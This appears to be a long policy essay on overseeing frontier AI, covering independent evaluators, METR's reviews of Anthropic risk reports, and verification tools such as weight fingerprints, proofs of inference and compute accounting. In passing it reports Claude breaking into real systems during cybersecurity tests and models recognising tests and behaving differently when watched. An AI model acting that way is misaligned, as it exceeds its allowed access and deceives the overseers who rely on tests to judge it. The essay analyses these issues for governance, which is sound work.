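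Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The company names the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio among its evaluators. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, so Accenture earns money when its clients adopt the product it is helping to evaluate.

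Countries have tested models together on a small scale. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. A network of institutes from several countries used Llama 3.1 for its first joint exercise in November 2024. Meta had already published the model's weights, so the network didn't need anyone's permission, but it also got no practice in handling a secret model.

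*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a permanent body that would decide which evaluations matter most, delegate them to accredited evaluators, and produce standards. The proposal is a response to a narrow pool of evaluators, badly allocated effort, barriers to sharing knowledge, and races to the bottom. Developers would be members alongside the evaluators. This might make developers more willing to give evaluators access, but it would also give them a part in running the body that examines them.

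The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so access doesn't have to depend on the developer's goodwill. But the experts would report to the Commission, and other governments would have to rely on what it chose to share.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The public version of the report had redactions, but METR read the internal version.

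Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. The report describes it as only "somewhat likely" that the company's precautions would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

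Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

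In the same review, the examples withheld from the public lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, the automated and human checks on what its models do. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have told from the gaps in the text that the missing material was unfavourable.

That reader could have reached the same overall rating as METR for a worse reason. A finding that the risk is low because the models can't do very much no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, while a finding that it is low because the safeguards are strong may hold for longer. A government about to vote on the next model needs to know which of these explanations its examiners believe.

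METR's published review passed this on without revealing the examples, as an intermediary should. But its terms were weak, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, none to its conclusions. The reviewers also based their work solely on the internal report, and describe it as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument was sound, but not whether the company had searched its own records properly.

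Another case from that summer shows why the records matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The request for records thus led Anthropic to find the missing transcripts before METR had reported anything. An examiner who read only the company's account of its first scan would have reported three incidents instead of four.

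The six evaluators who moved into Anthropic's offices had much better access. METR published their work on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But using the private data, METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

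This time readers saw much less of the evidence behind the verdict. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, so the redactions protected methods more than weapons knowledge. METR was allowed to say that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A few redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, so readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

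METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year, and its reviews give some idea of what an examiner can change. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed in February that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. A second version, in March, also assessed five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) then judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. One criticism was that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. The review took account of revisions METR expected Anthropic to make. An examiner with no vote can therefore get a developer to improve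 its argument, but that is less influence than getting it to delay a model.

### When a second examiner helps

In the earlier illustration, an examiner who catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones made the release vote worth 6.1 per model. Suppose the holders hire a second examiner with the same error rates and release a model only if both clear it. If their errors are independent, a dangerous model gets past both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a safe one passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value is

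V = 0.9 × 0.81 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.04 × 100 = 7.29 − 0.4 = 6.89

If the two always make the same errors, the value stays at 6.1 and the second examiner adds only a bill.

A second examiner can make things worse. If both examiners miss the same dangerous models but raise false alarms independently, the holders lose more safe models without catching any more dangerous ones, and the value falls to 7.29 − 2 = 5.29.

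Experts at a meeting summarised in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* worried that models recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A model that does this could easily fool every examiner who uses similar tests. False alarms often have more local causes, such as a bug in one team's software. If the newer models that the British institute examined behaved better because they recognised the test, a second institute using the same kind of test would add little evidence.

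Examiners who share a method also share its limits. METR often measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of that model had an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. An examiner who borrowed METR's tasks would have been just as uncertain about the upper end.

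Examiners who share a funder may all avoid the same unwelcome finding, even if their methods differ. Nationality can also make examiners less independent, because allied governments share information. Britain's cyber agency, for instance, learned of the secret cryptography findings from its American partner, so a government in Africa or Latin America that heard from both agencies did not get two fully independent opinions.

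So holders should look for a second examiner who is likely to make different mistakes from the first, even if that examiner is less skilled. A second examiner with a catch rate of only 60 per cent, the same false alarm rate as the first and independent errors would raise the value from 6.1 to 7.29 − 0.8 = 6.49. A perfect copy of the first examiner would leave it at 6.1.

The independence of examiners is hard to measure from outside, since two who agree may both be right. Holders could give both examiners the same set of models with known dangers, as in the auditing games, and count how often they miss the same ones. This would take many models, because an examiner who catches 80 per cent of the dangers leaves few misses to compare.

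### Capture, scarce experts and rival states

Some examiners will not be honest. A developer may have captured one, who then clears everything, and a hostile state may control another, who flags everything to slow a competitor. If the honest examiners have the same error rates as before and make errors independently, the rule for combining all the findings makes a large difference.

| Arrangement | All honest | One clears everything | One flags everything |
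|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 6.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Two, and both must clear the model | 6.89 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Three, and any two must clear it | 7.71 | 5.31 | 6.89 |

Two examiners protect the holders well against capture by the developer, but either of them can block every release. Three examiners who decide by majority still give a useful result if one of them cheats in either direction. This resembles international arbitration, where each side often appoints one member and those two choose a third. The developer's home state could name one examiner, the other holders could name a second, and those two examiners could choose a chair. The figures would be worse if the same government appointed both the chair and one of the other examiners.

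Examiners who work for months in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions, and some may hope for a job there, so a company rarely needs bribes to capture them. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee accountants after Enron. It would be a nonprofit whose standards the government approves, and it would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could recheck a sample of the auditors' work, as the Gujarat regulator did.

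Publishing evidence is another protection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that if evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to hire friendly evaluators. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, publishing an account of its methods but keeping its prompts and code private. The November assessment of Anthropic fell well short because so much of the evidence was secret. Cotra also wants competitors to learn enough to copy one another's safety methods. This would help safety, but some of the same details could help a competitor train a stronger model.

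Experts are scarce, and there is an enormous amount of evidence to read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Six people sharing the work and reading one transcript a minute would have needed nearly 13 working years. Examiners will therefore use AI to read for them, and if they use the developer's own model, they may miss what it misses. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, which may find errors but can hardly count as an independent opinion.

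Cooling-off periods make the shortage of experts worse, since many people with the right skills work for developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract parts of an audit, so that no single organisation needs every kind of expert. They also propose tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialities. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would let less experienced teams do some of the work, including teams from countries with few AI specialists.

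Distrust between states is probably the hardest of these problems. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's examiners read its companies' training methods. An examiner from a rival state could still watch agreed tests run on site and take away only the scores, as long as the developer could not swap in a different model. Examiners from countries that both sides accept could look more deeply. The experts at the RUSI meeting called for more participation from outside Western institutions. That would make the second examiner more independent and the arrangement fairer, provided the new examiners did more than repeat Western tests.

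### Standards for the examiners

Holders who receive findings from several examiners need to know how thorough each examiner was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. These levels describe how far a reader can rely on an audit, unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3, which cover what testers may use.

At the first level, which was the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. An examiner that reports to holders today should say plainly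 that a determined developer might have deceived it.

Under the proposal, each audit finding would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically when they no longer do. For METR's October verdict, one condition would be that the models' capabilities remain limited. Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote audits, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, but they also know the practical difficulties.

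Cotra doubts that audits can do much yet. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. Cotra would first have outside investigators produce new evidence by forming and testing hypotheses. An examiner's certificate may therefore be less useful to a government with a vote on release than a good account of what the examiner tried and failed to find out.

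The European Union is working out who may act as an examiner. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have when a developer hires them under the Code of Practice. It sought people with experience of high-quality evaluations or a record of influential writing on the subject. The workshop's scope excluded experts appointed by the Commission and the scientific panel that advises it.

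Anthropic says that the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a voluntary pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

These arrangements give foreign governments no special access. Brundage and colleagues propose that full audit reports go to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. A state with a vote on a model's release would learn no more than that unless the agreement that gave it the vote also gave it the right to see the examiners' full findings, or at least to question the examiners in private.

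## Checking that a decision is obeyed without exposing secrets

Suppose several governments read their examiners' findings and vote to bar a developer from training a larger model until next year. The developer promises to comply, but its chips are in locked buildings, and no one looking from outside can see whether they are training the forbidden model or answering customers' questions. If the governments can't find out, the developer can ignore the vote at little risk.

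Verification, or checking that a developer or state is following a rule, can deter cheating without catching every case. Let G be what a developer would gain by breaking the rule, P the penalty, and d the chance of detection. If a developer that is caught also loses the gain, cheating is profitable on average only when (1 − d) × G is greater than d × P, which means d is less than G/(G + P). With a gain of $1 billion and a penalty of $4 billion, a developer that cheats can expect to lose money if the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. With no penalty, it can expect to profit unless detection is certain.

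Inspectors would learn the most by reading the developer's code and logs, but these contain training methods the developer wants to keep from rivals. Arms control inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand when it suspects another of a violation. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. No inspector may come from either state. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the accused state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Inspectors may later examine departing vehicles, but they may not search people.

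Inside, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement known as managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial product. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspicion, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

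The host can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter, instead of opening them all. If banned work goes on in two of 20 buildings and the inspectors pick five at random, they have a 45 per cent chance of entering at least one of the two, and the other 15 buildings stay private.

Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count chips and read power meters while the developer's code stays hidden. But the 108-hour timetable for chemical inspections would be far too slow. A chemical plant may keep traces of what it made, but in that time a developer could stop a training run, delete the logs and send the weights elsewhere, or carry them out on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors checking AI developers would need meters and tamper-proof logs that were already running before anyone became suspicious. As of 2021, the chemical timetable had also had no real test, because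 no member had ever requested a challenge inspection.

A host can also hide too much. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a December 2010 exercise in which Norwegian inspectors visited a mock warhead store at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were built. As a result, the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would work, whether the host could fool a radiation detector, or whether someone could remove material by another route.

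The two governments concluded that foreign inspectors can enter secret sites safely, but that both sides should first agree on detailed procedures, because a cautious host will restrict an improvised visit too heavily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants can lose confidence in an inspection.

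### Information barriers

Inspectors can't examine a real warhead freely, because they might learn how to build one. An information barrier measures a secret object but shows only whether it passes an agreed test. Britain and Norway developed one for plutonium. A detector picks up gamma rays from the material, and a control unit calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is higher in weapons material. The unit shows only whether the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold. Hoibraten (2011) describes two early prototypes, one built in each country to a joint design, that showed only a green or red light.

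The team tried the device on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014. A year later Norway and the United Kingdom still described it as a research tool that worked in a laboratory.

According to Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the host must first make sure that the box measuring the warhead can't reveal a secret. The inspectors must make sure that the box's light reflects a real measurement, even though the box has probably been in the host's hands. A pass mark adds another weakness, because the host then knows exactly which substitutions would pass.

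### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser and his co-authors wanted a method that never records the secret. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, the bags almost certainly held the same number. Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the last two buckets.

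*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, applies this to warheads. The inspectors start with one warhead they believe is genuine, such as one they picked from a deployed missile, and want to know whether others are identical to it. The host sends a beam of neutrons through each warhead towards a bank of detectors, where the neutrons form tiny bubbles that both sides can count.

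An ordinary set of counts would amount to an X-ray picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly adds bubbles to each detector beforehand. If a detector would collect N_max bubbles with nothing in front of it, and N_ref with the genuine warhead in front of it, the host preloads N_max − N_ref. An identical warhead then produces a total of

(N_max − N_ref) + N_ref = N_max

in every detector. Say N_max is 1,200 and the host preloads 700. A genuine warhead adds 500 and brings the total to 1,200. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 600, for a total of 1,300. Random variation in a count of 1,200 is about √1,200, or 35, so chance would rarely produce an excess of 100. When the warhead is genuine, the inspectors see about 1,200 everywhere, which they could have predicted without a measurement.

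A dishonest host could preload some detectors to suit a fake warhead, so the inspectors choose at random which preloaded set goes with which object. If one object is a genuine warhead and the other is a fake, the host has a 1 in 2 chance that each set is matched with the object it was prepared for, and a 1 in 32 chance that this happens five times in a row. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence after five rounds at 95 per cent.

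In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on a stand-in for a warhead, made of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around that total. The team then tested four fakes. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing a steel cube all produced clear differences. The result was borderline when they replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, because identical objects would differ that much by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time.

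The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, so it tested the principle but not a working inspection system. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a second experimental method, which also detects a change of isotope. Inspectors can at most infer upper limits on the object's contents, and the host can make these limits too high to be useful by placing extra material in the beam.

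### Fingerprints for model weights

Comparing AI models is easier than comparing warheads, because a model's weights are stored in files and two copies of a file can be identical. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody has a practical way to find a different file with the same hash or to recover the weights from it. A developer that gives examiners the hash when testing begins commits itself to one set of weights. If it later sells a model with a different hash, the test results don't cover that model.

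Calculating a hash takes an ordinary computer minutes or hours, even for the largest models. A matching hash only proves that two files are the same, so someone must also confirm that the machines serving customers are running the tested file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having a protected chip hash the model and its code and sign the result with a private key, so that an inspector can compare the tested model with the one in use.

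The hash of the weights doesn't cover the filters and instructions around the model, so a developer would have to commit to these separately. A harmless repair changes the hash as completely as a dangerous modification, so an agreement has to specify which changes require new tests.

### Proofs that a model gave an answer

A government that sends questions to a model over the internet can't tell from the replies which weights produced them. The developer might answer test questions with a safer model. A proof of inference ties each reply to the model's fingerprint.

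Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the calculation takes about n³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For n = 8,000, the check takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and connect them to a commitment to the weights, so the checker doesn't need the weights.

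Producing the proof is expensive, but the size of model that researchers can handle has grown quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, reached 13 billion weights in 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and thinks it could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve has handled a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the cost at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress", according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

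FlashProve hides the weights, which matters most for a closed model. But by default a proof covers only one token, and a reply that the developer has cut short passes as complete, so the developer could cut an answer off before its dangerous part. These criticisms come from Solberg, whose own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

Sable has proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for about 6 cents. The proof is about 140 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds. At that rate, a test with 10,000 such runs would cost about $640 and take one card nearly 11 days. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights. Two tests of that size would produce more proofs than that, so Sable suits models whose weights are already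 public.

Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary chips can round the same calculation differently each time. Sable's whole-number version of one model picked the same most likely next token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. A developer would have to sell the whole-number version, or the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one customers use. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove replies from unmodified commercial software, but the main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds.

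A weaker check can be much faster. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only a sample of the calculation. It took about 6 milliseconds to commit to a run, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one on a 7-billion-weight model. However, the developer has to reveal some weights for each check, and the check may miss a small change outside the sample.

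Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion weights, and proving the part of the work it handles took up to 131 seconds for 512 tokens. A frontier training run processes trillions of tokens, so at that speed a developer could prove only a tiny sample of the run.

Even a perfect proof of inference, which can show that a particular model gave a harmless answer, can't show that the question was a good test or that the model wasn't hiding an ability.

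### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that encrypts its data to keep it secret from everyone else, including the machine's owner. If a model is tested inside one, the developer can keep the model's weights secret and the tester can keep its questions secret, which is useful if the questions concern weapons or if the developer might train the model on them.

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test and release only the score.
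2. The chip loads the program, calculates its hash and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed.
3. Both sides check the signature, then send the weights and the questions in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and deletes the rest.

If the hardware is sound, the signature proves that the agreed program ran. The model runs much faster than with a cryptographic proof, because the chip does the normal calculation once. But neither side can see whether the other supplied the secret input it promised, so the developer still has to commit to a fingerprint of the weights first.

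*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, describes this set-up as one approach to confidential audits. It also reports that current enclaves are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights can take up several terabytes. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the method is nearly complete in theory for basic tests, but today's hardware may not be secure enough for checks between states.

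### Accounting for computing power

Governments can check a limit on training without seeing the model, by counting the operations used to train it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations, which would rule out repeating the training of many recent models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, common NVIDIA AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

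The limit of 16 chips makes sense if each chip does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would then take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Ten thousand chips would pass the upper threshold in a little over two days.

A count of chips shows how much training a site could do, but not what it did. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes early work on telling tasks apart by their electricity use. These readings are coarse, which makes them less informative but also less likely to leak a training method. Under another proposal, an inspector could fill a chip's memory with random data and then ask for parts of the data back, to show that there was no room for a hidden model.

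Inspectors could also record what a data centre's models receive and produce, then repeat a random sample of the work on machines they trust. If 1 in 100 recorded jobs were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Differences in rounding can stop a rerun from matching an honest record, although researchers have built a prototype that deals with this. A developer could still hide work by not recording it.

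Meters and chip records are cheap compared with the chips, but they have to cover nearly every large site to be useful. Nobody has yet tested such a system between rival states.

### Undeclared models

Fingerprints, proofs and enclaves only help with models the developer has declared. A developer could submit one model for testing and train another elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and challenge inspections. Their best argument is that frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few suppliers and are hard to hide.

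Hiding a finished model is much easier. At four bits per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes and fits in the memory of three H100s, so a limit of 16 chips would let someone run a stolen or forbidden model without inspection. Because better training methods can make up for less computing power, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict some AI research. That would be harder to verify than a chip count, and inspectors might have to read the methods that developers want to protect.

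### Hardware that one side does not trust

An enclave's signature is only as trustworthy as the company that installed the key. If the chip comes from NVIDIA, the Chinese government would have to trust an American company that the US government might pressure. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises for the H100. A state with the chip in its own building could attempt one.

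Cryptographic proofs avoid much of this problem, because a government can check them on its own computer. For sensors, the two sides can use random choice, as in the warhead experiments. The inspectors might bring ten identical meters, let the host take apart any five, and then install the other five. The host can look for hidden transmitters, and the inspectors know that the host didn't build the meters.

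The host could still replace a meter after the inspectors leave. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) proposes detectors that are nearly impossible to copy. The inspector shines a laser into each one from many angles and keeps a private record of how it scatters the light. A replacement would scatter the light differently.

Rivals can sometimes design such equipment together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judge verification one of the more suitable areas for cooperation, but warn that a participant could plant a back door in shared equipment. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons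 secrets.

### Inspections that leak

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information. Even a red or green light can do so if inspectors repeat the check often enough. If they could choose a new threshold each time, every answer would halve the range of possible values, and 20 answers could narrow a secret number to about a millionth of its original range. Test scores from an enclave carry more information than a light, so the two sides should agree in advance on the questions, the precision of the score and the number of attempts.

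An inspector can also learn from what a host chooses to cover. If a developer hides one rack of machines and leaves the others open, a rival may guess where the new work is. Random selection reduces this problem, and so does covering ordinary equipment as well as secret equipment. The rules for chemical inspectors also forbid keeping material that turns out to be irrelevant. AI inspectors could examine logs on the developer's premises and take away only an agreed finding.

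### Checks that governments could use now

Some decisions are much easier to check than others.

| Decision | Check available now | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not sell this model | Ordinary customers look for it on the market | Sell it privately or under another name |
| Sell only the tested version | Inspectors compare fingerprints at the data centre | Change the filters, or switch models after the visit |
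| Keep a safeguard in place | Testers send requests from ordinary accounts | Remove the safeguard for selected customers |
| Do not train above a limit | Inspectors count declared chips and read power meters | Use hidden chips or more efficient methods |
| Stop using a model internally | Inspectors who work on site read the logs | Keep some use out of the logs |

All the on-site checks depend on the developer's consent or a law that gives inspectors access. Proofs of inference can already support some tests, especially of open-weight models, but they take too much computation for a developer to attach one to every reply from a frontier model. Enclaves suit smaller models when both sides trust the chipmaker.

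*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI. As with examiners, several weak checks can be useful together if their errors are independent. Three independent checks that each have a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation would together catch it 78 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the earlier example.

The British and Norwegian experience suggests that governments should agree on the inspections before they need them. If they vote for a pause before installing meters or deciding who may enter the data centres, they will at first have to trust the developer's claim that it has paused, and the developer could use that time to move the work elsewhere.

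## Involving citizens who cannot see the restricted evidence

Governments that vote on a frontier model take risks on behalf of people who will never read a test transcript. A citizens' assembly is one way to involve them. It is a group of residents chosen by lot who study a question, discuss it and recommend an answer. Showing hazardous information to dozens or hundreds of randomly chosen people would defeat the purpose of restricting it, so the members would have to work from summaries, which suits some questions much better than others.

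### Questions of value and questions of fact

In the earlier calculation, a holder should refuse a release when p, the chance of disaster, is greater than B/L, the benefit divided by the loss. The value of p is a matter of fact. It depends on what the model can do and how often its safeguards fail, and a vote among non-experts is a poor way to estimate it.

Comparing B with L is mostly a value judgement. People have to decide how much faster medical research would justify a given chance of a deadly attack, and whether it matters that the benefits go mainly to rich countries while everyone shares the danger. They can't settle these questions by reading test transcripts. An assembly could hear about the possible harms and benefits in general terms and decide to accept at most a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster. If examiners then estimate the chance at 2 to 5 per cent, the risk exceeds that limit,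 so the assembly's answer is clear even though its members never saw the evidence.

If the examiners' range is 0.1 to 3 per cent, the answer is less clear. How cautious to be when experts are unsure is a value judgement, but a sensible judgement depends on why they are unsure, and the reason may be secret.

Technical choices can also involve hidden value judgements. Suppose examiners can run a test at a strict or a lenient setting. The strict setting catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30 per cent of safe ones, while the lenient setting catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent. With the values used earlier, the strict setting is worth 5.3 per model and the lenient one 4.55. But if a disaster is only half as bad as assumed, the lenient setting is better, by 6.55 to 5.8. The right setting therefore depends on how bad a disaster would be, and examiners who choose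 it by themselves make that judgement for everyone.

The August 2026 blog post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends using assemblies to set out values and acceptable risks, and to judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because time is short and the details may be hazardous. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had set beforehand. The later review is the hardest of these tasks to do from summaries, because officials may have acted on evidence the assembly can't see.

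### How an assembly works

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that this Swiss university centre held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 of them to match the population as closely as possible on age, sex, education and other traits. A lottery can correct for graduates volunteering more often, but it can't correct for the low uptake, since only about one in 40 of the people invited were willing and able to spend two weekends discussing AI.

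On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI from a professor and talked with two members of parliament. On the second day, they questioned experts and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the third, they narrowed these to five issues and set objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals, debated them and voted on the wording, while organisers edited the text on a large screen. They produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

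None of this required secret evidence. An assembly on a frontier model would run into it at several stages.

| Stage | What members do | Where restricted evidence matters |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by lot | Accept or decline a place | If members need security clearance, a government can exclude some of them |
| Briefing | Read and hear a balanced account | They get the public version of the risk briefing |
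| Questioning | Put questions to experts | An examiner may know the answer but not be allowed to give it |
| Deliberation | Weigh the arguments in small groups | They may guess at what is missing, and guess wrongly |
| Recommendation | Vote and record their reasons | Officials need to know which findings the vote depended on, in case secret evidence contradicts them |

Questioning is probably the hardest stage, because when an examiner refuses to answer, members can't tell whether the refusal protects the public or the developer.

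### Experiments on AI

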